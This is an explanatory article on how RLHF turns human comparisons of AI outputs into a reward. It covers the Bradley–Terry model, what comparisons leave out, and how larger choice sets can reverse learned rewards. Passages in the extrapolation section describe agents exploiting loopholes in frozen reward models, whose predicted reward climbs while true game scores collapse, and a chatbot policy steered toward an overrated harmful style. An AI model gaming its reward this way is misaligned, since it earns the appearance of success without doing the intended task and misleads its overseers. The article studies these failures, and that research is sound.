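# Learning reward from human comparisons of AI samples, and how such comparisons mislead

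## How does a ranking of AI outputs become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns more of some numerical reward. In a video game, that reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so in RLHF people compare examples of the system's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, fitted to those choices, then supplies the reward.

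The policy is the system in training, a rule for producing outputs given a situation such as a user's request. A sample is one output or stretch of behaviour. A rater is a person who compares samples, or an AI model standing in for that person. The reward model is a learned function that gives each sample a single number. Designers want this number to match the intended reward, which is the score the sample would get if the score measured exactly what they want. Nobody observes the intended reward directly, so the match depends on how much can be learned about it from the raters' choices.

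### One comparison, start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts, and then collected comparisons from about 40 contractors.

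One of their example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose the policy writes two samples, one with generic tips and one with steps a person could take this week, and a rater picks the second. The prompt, the winner and the loser become one entry in the dataset.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. The policy then answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The method is affordable because no person reads those answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a learner may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone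 could pay people to judge. Their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's experience.

One more term enters the score. The usual recipe subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as:

reward model's score − β × log(probability of the sample under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for samples like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse into producing only a few high-scoring answers.

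The recipe worked well when raters compared samples, which is the same kind of judgment that the training optimised. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as those who had.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of sample A. The model assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

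P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and under this formula it equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If raters choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the margin is ln 3, about 1.10. A 90% preference means odds of nine to one and a margin of ln 9, about 2.20. An even split gives a margin of zero.

To fit the scores, the training procedure minimises a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

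loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a margin back into a probability. The loss is large whenever the reward model gave a low probability to the rater's choice. Suppose four raters judge the pair and three pick A. With a margin of zero, the average loss is 0.69. At a margin of 1.10 it falls to its minimum, 0.56. At 2.20 it rises back to 0.65, because the loss on the one dissenting vote has become very large.

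Without the dissenter, every increase in the margin lowers the loss a little further, so no finite margin is best. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the general condition for finite scores: however the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. A reward model with few votes on any one pair has to learn how large the margin should be from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one sample is plainly better. This kept any predicted preference from exceeding 95%.

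The scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the margins between answers nor the predicted choices. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that if raters choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, the best-fitting reward recovers the preferences behind their choices, up to such an added constant. They also showed that a wrong assumption about how raters choose can produce a badly tuned policy.

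Raters often see more than two samples. The softmax choice model extends the formula to any set shown, meaning all the samples a rater sees in one question:

P(A chosen from the set) = exp(r(A)) / [sum of exp(r) over every sample in the set]

If A has a score of ln 3 and is shown with two samples that score zero, raters should choose A three times in five and each of the others once in five. The odds between A and either of the others are still three to one, as they were for the pair alone. The assumption that adding options leaves these odds unchanged is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

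The Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of softmax choices, first the best of the whole set, then the best of what remains, and so on. Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler method. They had raters rank four to nine samples, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine samples gave 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

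Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does not train a separate reward model. It scores each sample as β times the log ratio in the drift penalty above, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry loss to train the policy directly on the comparisons, so it relies on the same assumptions about raters.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

Asking raters to score each sample out of ten would avoid most of this machinery, but useful scores must be both sensitive and consistent. They must be sensitive because a policy gets no extra reward for a small improvement that leaves its score unchanged. They must be consistent so that a 7 given on Monday means the same as a 7 given on Friday to a response to a different prompt. A rater who uses the scale finely enough to register small improvements will find it very hard to use it the same way every time. Any inconsistency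 between two separate scores adds error to the estimated difference between the samples, whereas a rater who sees both samples together can judge the difference directly.

A score of 7 is also hard to interpret, because people often have no absolute sense of how good an answer is and judge it against what else the system could have said. Early in training, when every sample is poor, honest scores would cluster at the bottom of the scale, but a rater could still say which of two bad answers is better.

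Christiano and colleagues reported from experience, without measuring it, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. In a related experiment, they replaced human raters with a program that knew the true reward and could supply either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on the task when the answers are error-free, and the general argument for them depends on how people judge.

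Comparisons have another advantage over demonstrations, because a rater can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone now trains on pairs reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps ratings as extra information.

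### Where the method came from

The statistics are much older than AI. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that the same person, shown the same two specimens twice, may judge them differently. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes varies between occasions, following a bell curve. The more often one specimen is judged better than another, the further apart the two must be on the scale.

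Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley–Terry formula a year later, in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues note that the formula usually gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's bell curve, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. *Paired Comparisons*, by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main early uses. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the rule for sets of any size from an axiom relating choices from a large set to choices from a smaller one.

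Machine learning researchers had worked with human preferences for years, mostly on small problems, before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The method did less well on Atari, where it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell short on others. With human raters, it never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Other groups soon applied the method to text, first for summaries and then for general instructions.

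### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now used alongside two other sources of reward. Programs can check some outputs, for instance by running code against tests. A judge, usually an AI model, scores others using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the prompt. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on these two kinds of reward as a standard stage in making a language model. Human comparisons are still used where no answer is simply correct.

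Companies publish little about how they collect preference data. Lambert considers the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best public examples, and NVIDIA's reports on its Nemotron models are also detailed, though the practices they describe may not be typical of other developers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training the model first with automatically checked rewards, which is the main stage, then on long software tasks, and then with RLHF to improve instruction following and general conversation quality.

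The rater inside that last stage is an AI model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains how NVIDIA built one, a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning about the answers before it scores them. NVIDIA trained it on preference data that included HelpSteer3 and votes from the public site Arena, where visitors compare chatbots. So people's comparisons still shape the reward, at one remove. Reports differ in what the AI rater compares:

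- In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it compares every pair among the policy's answers to a prompt.
- In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it compares each answer with a fixed one from another company's model, and the reward averages its scores on separate rubrics. The training data there include newly collected preferences.
- In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, an answer earns 1 if the AI rater finds it at least as good as a reference answer and 0 if it is worse.

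Whether a reward model does better by writing a judgment or by giving only a score depends partly on its size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that at 7 to 8 billion parameters, score-only models did better than generative ones, which write a judgment. Larger score-only models gained little, even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

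Rubrics, too, often depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one model to write a rubric and another to judge answers by it, and trains both to predict which of two answers was preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does something similar for long research reports. In its tests, general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences barely better than chance, while rubrics written for the specific question did much better.

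Comparisons also measure how models perform against each other. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports wins, losses and ties against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in Chinese writing. According to Lambert, Arena has built a business on this kind of testing, with revenue of about $100 million a year.

### What the pipeline assumes

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the standard framework, which starts with a person whose wishes fit some reward function. They warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways. Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions under which economists can represent preferences by one number hold in RLHF. The pipeline depends on at least the following assumptions.

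- A single score per sample can account for the choices, so preferences never run in cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- The rater notices everything in a sample that matters to the designers.
- Raters' mistakes are random slips, and apart from a small constant rate they become rarer as the margin grows.
- A rater's impression of one sample does not depend on its neighbour, which Thurstone assumed for handwriting even though he thought a very fine specimen probably made the other look slightly worse.
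- Adding a sample to the set shown leaves the odds between the others unchanged.
- Designers can pool the choices of many raters as if one person had made them, although two of the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time.
- How often a sample wins also measures how much better it is.
- The samples that raters compared resemble the ones the policy will produce after training has changed it.

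## What does a comparison leave out even when the rater judges correctly?

The learned reward can be wrong even when the rater correctly picks the better of two samples, because that choice gives no information about several things the designers need to know.

### No zero point

Someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathroom. One policy writes two harmful answers. Both recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, and one also recommends opening a window. Another policy writes two good answers. Both recommend a safe cleaner, and one adds how long to leave it on. Suppose that in each pair, raters choose the answer with the extra advice nine times out of ten.

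| Answer | Intended reward | Wins against its partner | Fitted score, with the weaker answer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mentions the window | −7.8 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Harmful | −10 | 10% | 0 |
| Good, mentions the waiting time | 8.2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Good | 6 | 10% | 0 |

The two pairs have identical labels, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same margin. Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change that margin.

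Comparing a harmful answer with a good one would reveal the gap between the pairs, but only if the samples include both kinds. Even then, the labels would not show where zero lies on the reward scale, because four harmful answers with the same spacing would produce the same labels as these four.

When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant c can differ from one prompt to the next. A trained reward model outputs a definite number for every answer, but the part shared by all answers to a prompt comes from how the network happens to generalise. OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT scores by one constant for the whole model, which left the differences between prompts unchanged. Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, but raters would then have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax. *Rethinking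 Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) found no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within one prompt.

The missing zero point is usually harmless when training a chatbot, because the policy chooses among answers to one prompt and c raises all their scores equally. It matters when the system has to decide whether any answer is good enough to show. Best-of-N sampling draws N samples and returns the one with the highest score, so if all of them are bad it returns the least bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) tested this on film-review text and found that the number of unacceptable outputs it let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. This is probably because more draws, which should turn up better answers, also give bad answers more chances to receive a mistakenly high score. Letting raters reject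 both answers is one way to supply a zero point, and a customer-service bot could then pass the conversation to a person when none of its answers is good enough.

### Strength comes from how often choices vary

A label records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the gap from how often raters choose the other answer, but that frequency can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

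If 99 raters in 100 prefer an answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, the fitted margin is ln 99, about 4.60. If two other answers give opposite advice about a risky operation and well-informed raters split 60 to 40, the margin is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The spelling mistake then counts for about eleven times as much as the advice, although bad advice could kill the patient. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that comparisons can mislead even when raters agree. Nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two corrections as equally important.

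These margins directly affect how much training changes the model. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(margin ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β set to 1, the odds of avoiding the spelling mistake are multiplied by 99, while the odds of giving the better-liked advice on the operation are multiplied by only 1.5.

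When raters unanimously prefer one sample, a larger reward gap always fits their votes better, so the gap keeps growing during training until a setting limits it, such as early stopping, a penalty on large outputs or an assumed fixed rate of rater error. When one sample is obviously better, the size of the learned gap therefore depends largely on that setting.

Near-unanimous votes cause a milder version of the same problem. Sun and colleagues showed that an error in the estimated choice probability p causes an error in the margin roughly 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)] times as large. Moving p from 50% to 50.5% changes the margin by 0.02, while moving it from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.70. They conclude that raters should compare answers fairly close in quality, though other considerations also affect which pairs to show.

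In reward modelling, a given answer also typically appears in only one comparison, so nobody observes how often it would win if raters repeated that comparison. By contrast, Sun and colleagues note that Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot.

Even with unlimited data, the unit of measurement would come from an assumption. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), each answer has an average reward r and a spread s, which describes how much reactions to it vary. The probability that A beats B is

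Φ[(r(A) − r(B)) ÷ √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Doubling every reward and every spread leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by assuming the same amount of noise for every answer. If an answer in fact provokes unusually varied reactions, the model has no place to record that except in a smaller margin.

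A comparison leaves out how much better one answer is than the other, and how much this matters depends on the use. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is true for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but training adjusts a single network for all prompts at once, so improving the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one policy that corrects a dangerous medical error, a change worth 100 units, and a second that polishes two other answers, each worth 0.2. The second policy wins on two of the three prompts, although the first adds far more value. They proved that no algorithm restricted to win-or-lose labels can choose the preferred policy from every possible set of candidates. They also found such trade-offs in a training run with direct preference optimization, where 27%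 of the prompts they tracked had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

Raters also stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some advantage was to be expected, since the first model had trained on the same kind of number that the test measured. Still, the stated amounts followed a pattern that a model could learn, and training on choices missed much of it.

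### Many reward functions fit the same comparisons

A robot or game-playing system acts over many steps and can earn reward at each one. The usual model assumes that raters compare stretches of behaviour by their total reward. Different step rewards can produce the same comparisons, a problem known as partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the rewards would go undetected even with infinite data from raters who followed the assumed choice rule exactly.

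When raters compare complete runs, one such change is potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is an arbitrary function, not the bell curve, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, suppose a robot earns an extra 5 points for entering a doorway and loses 5 for leaving it. A run that passes through the doorway ends with the same total as before. The rewards for individual steps change, but every comparison and the best policy stay the same.

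Comparisons of short clips taken from anywhere in a run are more informative. In principle, they determine every reward except those for steps that cannot happen. But this result requires raters to compare clips of different lengths, including a single step against nothing. In practice, both clips are usually the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison.

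That constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which the agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy avoids the goal forever. The policy here controls how many times it collects the constant, whereas a chatbot's answer receives c only once. Researchers often remove the problem by forcing every episode to last equally long, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the practice is so common.

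Comparisons can leave out more when the rater is perfectly consistent. Knox and colleagues give an agent the choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. In both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the agent can't learn from the labels whether to gamble.

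If the rater's random mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry rule, they would help distinguish prizes of different sizes. The rater would prefer a prize of 9 to the safe result with odds of about 8,100 to 1, and a prize of 11 with odds of about 60,000 to 1. Telling the two prizes apart would take tens of thousands of judgments of the same pair, and human error would have to follow the formula precisely even at such extreme odds.

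Skalse and colleagues conclude that, for most kinds of data, ambiguity about the reward is harmless for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they show only the order of outcomes, which is not enough to identify the best policy when chance is involved. The ambiguity can also matter when the environment changes. If a step was impossible in the simulator but can happen in the real world, the comparisons place no limit on its reward.

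### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

All of this assumes that a rater who watches a clip adds up the reward collected in it. Knox and colleagues suspected that people often judge how good the decisions were, meaning how close each action came to the best one available. They measured this by regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = best total achievable from the clip's start − (reward collected in the clip + best total achievable from its end)

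Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point with each step and starts 5 steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The van's reward is −2 in both clips. The first clip leaves it 3 steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it 7 steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A rater who counts only the reward has no preference, but one who follows the logistic formula with regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

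The two standards can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The second car loses some reward for the scrape and the first has lost none yet, so the reward collected is higher for the car that is about to crash.

Knox and colleagues tested which standard people use by teaching online workers a delivery game and its payoffs, then having them compare clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better than reward collected did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). When the difference in reward collected was held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's position more.

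The regret model's advantage is moderate and comes from one game whose rules the workers had just learned. Both models produced nearly optimal policies when data were plentiful, and the regret model's lead was clearer when data were scarce. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less likely in a field they do not know. Instructions may matter too, since some experimenters tell raters to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

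*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm is designed as if they judged by reward. The learned score then measures how good an action is compared with the best alternative in that environment, rather than the action's reward.

Such a score may be wrong once the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, worth 0 and 10. Swapping the two rewards leaves the action's average value at 5, so a rater who judges decisions makes the same choices either way. If the first outcome later becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 1 under one version and 9 under the other. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that no number of regret-based comparisons could determine which version is right.

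The distinction matters less in practice for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the most common way of fine-tuning language models with RLHF follows from either assumption.

### Scores for behaviour nobody compared

A reward model scores even samples unlike anything in its training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only in the region of samples they cover. Outside that region, the scores are extrapolations. One way to check them is to train a new policy on the finished reward model, because the new policy will produce behaviour that the original policy had stopped producing or never tried.

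In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs on nine video games, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the true game score stood in for the human rater, so the labels were accurate. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward climbed while their game scores collapsed.

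The original agents trained alongside a reward model that kept receiving new labels. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips shown to raters, they preferred the other clips, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when labelling had stopped. A policy that performs well is therefore weak evidence that its reward model would be safe to reuse.

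In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for the cause in simpler settings, using artificial raters that followed the true reward and the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling. More training made the original policies better and the new ones worse.

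They hypothesize that a well-practised runner supplies almost only clips of good running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward model has had few examples from which to learn which kind of flailing is an improvement. In a small grid world, longer practice did not cause this harm.

The extrapolation showed up directly in a different grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons barely covered the other room, and the reward models sometimes scored places in it higher than anything in the correct room. Some new policies ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models lowered these mistaken scores, because the networks tended to make different mistakes, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues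 warn that averaging may not work at a larger scale.

Low error on the training data does not rule this failure out. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when an accurate reward model can still lead to a bad policy. A summary by Lukas Fluri, with the same title, gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If answers in that style make up a millionth of the training data, the largest possible error in scoring them adds only a millionth of the reward's range to the average error. Training on the reward model can then steer the policy towards that style.

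Adding data helps, but it may not be enough to guarantee a good policy. If the data include every possible behaviour, a low enough average error does guarantee one, but the error must be lower when the rarest behaviour is less frequent. If the allowed error is fixed, there may be no safe dataset. Suppose the allowed average error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies whose behaviours do not overlap. At least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less, so a reward model could overrate it and stay within the limit.

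These are worst-case results, in which a dataset counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low error would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks usually do better than the worst case, and it is unclear from Fluri's summary how many of the failures seen in practice come from reward models with low error.

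## Why can a choice among three or more samples reverse the learned reward?

OpenAI showed InstructGPT's raters four to nine samples at a time to collect comparisons faster. Unlike pairs, larger sets can lead a reward model to score the samples most raters prefer below the samples they like less, even with unlimited data and raters who make no mistakes. This happens when the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and the set contains samples that are nearly interchangeable.

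### The red bus and the blue bus

Write P(x | S) for the probability that a rater picks sample x from the set S. IIA holds if, for any two samples x and y and any two sets S and T that contain both,

P(x | S) ÷ P(y | S) = P(x | T) ÷ P(y | T)

The softmax choice model always satisfies this condition, because both ratios equal exp(r(x) − r(y)), which does not depend on what else is in the set.

Luce based his 1959 theory of choice on IIA, and the economist Gérard Debreu objected to it a year later. Blavatskyy (2023) restates the objection in its now familiar form. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the city adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But IIA requires the car and the blue bus to stay equally likely. Since the two buses are equally attractive,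 each of the three options then gets a third, and the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. Debreu's own example used a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a version with text. A chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs while the other half prefer cats, so they choose "dog" and "cat" equally often. Adding "feline" as a third option splits the cat lovers' choices, so "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each and "dog" keeps its half. The odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from even to two to one. A softmax model with equal scores would instead predict a third for each word. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences about text violate IIA in general, because almost any message has alternatives that say virtually the same thing.

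*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual derivation of the softmax formula, which makes the faulty assumption easier to see. In it, a person gives each option a fixed score plus a random amount and picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the softmax formula exactly. When the random amounts stand for personal taste, independence means that a person's liking for "cat" gives no clue to their liking for "feline".

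Nobody in the pet example is confused or changes their mind. The odds shift because cat lovers split their votes, as supporters of two similar candidates do in an election. (People do sometimes judge two options differently because of a third, but that is a separate problem.)

### How the less popular kind gets the higher score

Xu and colleagues worked out when vote splitting reverses a learned reward. Their model has two kinds of sample and two types of rater. A share p of raters likes only the popular kind, the rest like only the other kind, and everyone is indifferent between samples of the kind they like. The policy being trained generates the samples, each of the popular kind with probability ζ. Each question shows K samples, and the rater picks a favourite.

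A set containing only one kind of sample gives no information about which kind is better, so only mixed sets matter. The average share of popular samples in a mixed set is

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) ÷ (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

If both kinds of sample had the same score, the softmax model would predict that raters choose a popular sample from mixed sets a fraction F(ζ) of the time. They actually do so a fraction p of the time, however many popular samples the set contains. When p is below F(ζ), raters choose the popular kind less often than equal scores would predict, so the fitted model gives it a lower score than the other kind.

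Suppose the policy already produces the popular kind 80% of the time.

| Samples shown | F(0.8) | Share of raters the popular kind needs to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | More than 50% |
| 3 | 0.60 | More than 60% |
| 4 | 0.66 | More than about 66% |
| 9 | 0.77 | More than about 77% |

With pairs, F is one half for any ζ, because a mixed pair always contains one sample of each kind, and the majority's preference prevails. As K grows, F approaches ζ, so a kind that makes up 80% of the policy's output needs the support of close to 80% of raters when K is large. A policy that has learned to produce mostly what people like is therefore more prone to the reversal than one that produces both kinds equally.

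Xu and colleagues simulated this with 60% of raters liking the popular kind. The standard RLHF recipe and direct preference optimization both learned to produce the popular kind when trained on choices between pairs, but produced the less popular kind almost every time when trained on choices from larger sets. Xu and colleagues also proved that, whenever p is below F(ζ), the probability of producing the popular kind falls to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

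The collapse is so complete partly because the training objective gives the reward more weight as data accumulates, until the penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly matters. If the penalty is fixed, the damage depends on its strength, β. With β at 1, a reversed margin of ln(4/3), about 0.29, would shift the optimal policy's odds by a factor of only 4/3. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, and at that strength the same margin would shift the odds by a factor of more than a million. Training rarely reaches the optimum, but a small reversal in the learned reward can still have a large effect.

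### A test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested real reward models for this error using answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short "no", while GPT-4 added a detail or two about Oppenheimer. GPT-4 also simulated the raters. Its instructions described someone who wanted to learn more about the question with probability 0.7, and someone who wanted a concise answer otherwise. The raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw two answers or four.

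Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 questions that each showed one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and another on 800 questions that each showed one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. They started both from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer around 70% of the time, about as well as any fixed preference could do with raters who split 70 to 30. The one trained on sets of four did so less than 50% of the time and tended to rate GPT-3.5's answers higher.

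When three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A softmax model that fits these numbers has to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher than each GPT-4 answer.

The experiment shows that a neural network trained in the ordinary way can make the predicted error. It gives little idea of how often this happens in practice, because all the answers respond to a single prompt (Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results), the raters are simulated, and the reward model is small. The raters were also instructed in a way that made them care mostly about one difference, which is close to the two-type population in the theory. Human raters would probably notice more differences among three GPT-4 answers, though they might not if the answers differed only in wording.

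People also choose a single favourite from several samples outside experiments. Xu and colleagues mention customer-service tools that suggest several replies to a human agent. The agent sends one of them, and that choice is useful feedback.

Some training methods have a related problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people like one idea and 40% another, the policy should express the ideas in that proportion. The method uses the log of the policy's own probability for a message as that message's reward. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase the popular idea and m ways to phrase the other. Fitting pairs with one message of each kind makes each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other, so the popular idea's total probability is 15 ÷ (15 + m). That is 60% when m is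 10, as intended, but only 13% when m is 100. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for a method called sequence likelihood calibration. They predict that both methods would favour long answers, which can be phrased in more ways than short ones, but they did not test this on real language models.

### One set of opinions, fitted four ways

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust, but this depends on what the raters reported.

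Suppose raters choose among three samples, y1, y2 and y3. All of them like y1 and y2 equally and choose between those two at random, but 60% prefer both to y3 and 40% prefer y3 to both. In a direct comparison, y1 would beat y3 60% of the time, so the score of y3 minus the score of y1 should be ln(40/60) = ln(2/3), about −0.41.

Suppose first that raters name only their favourite. They choose y1 30% of the time, y2 30%, and y3 40%. A softmax fit reproduces these shares by giving y3 a reward that is ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, higher than y1's, which reverses the order.

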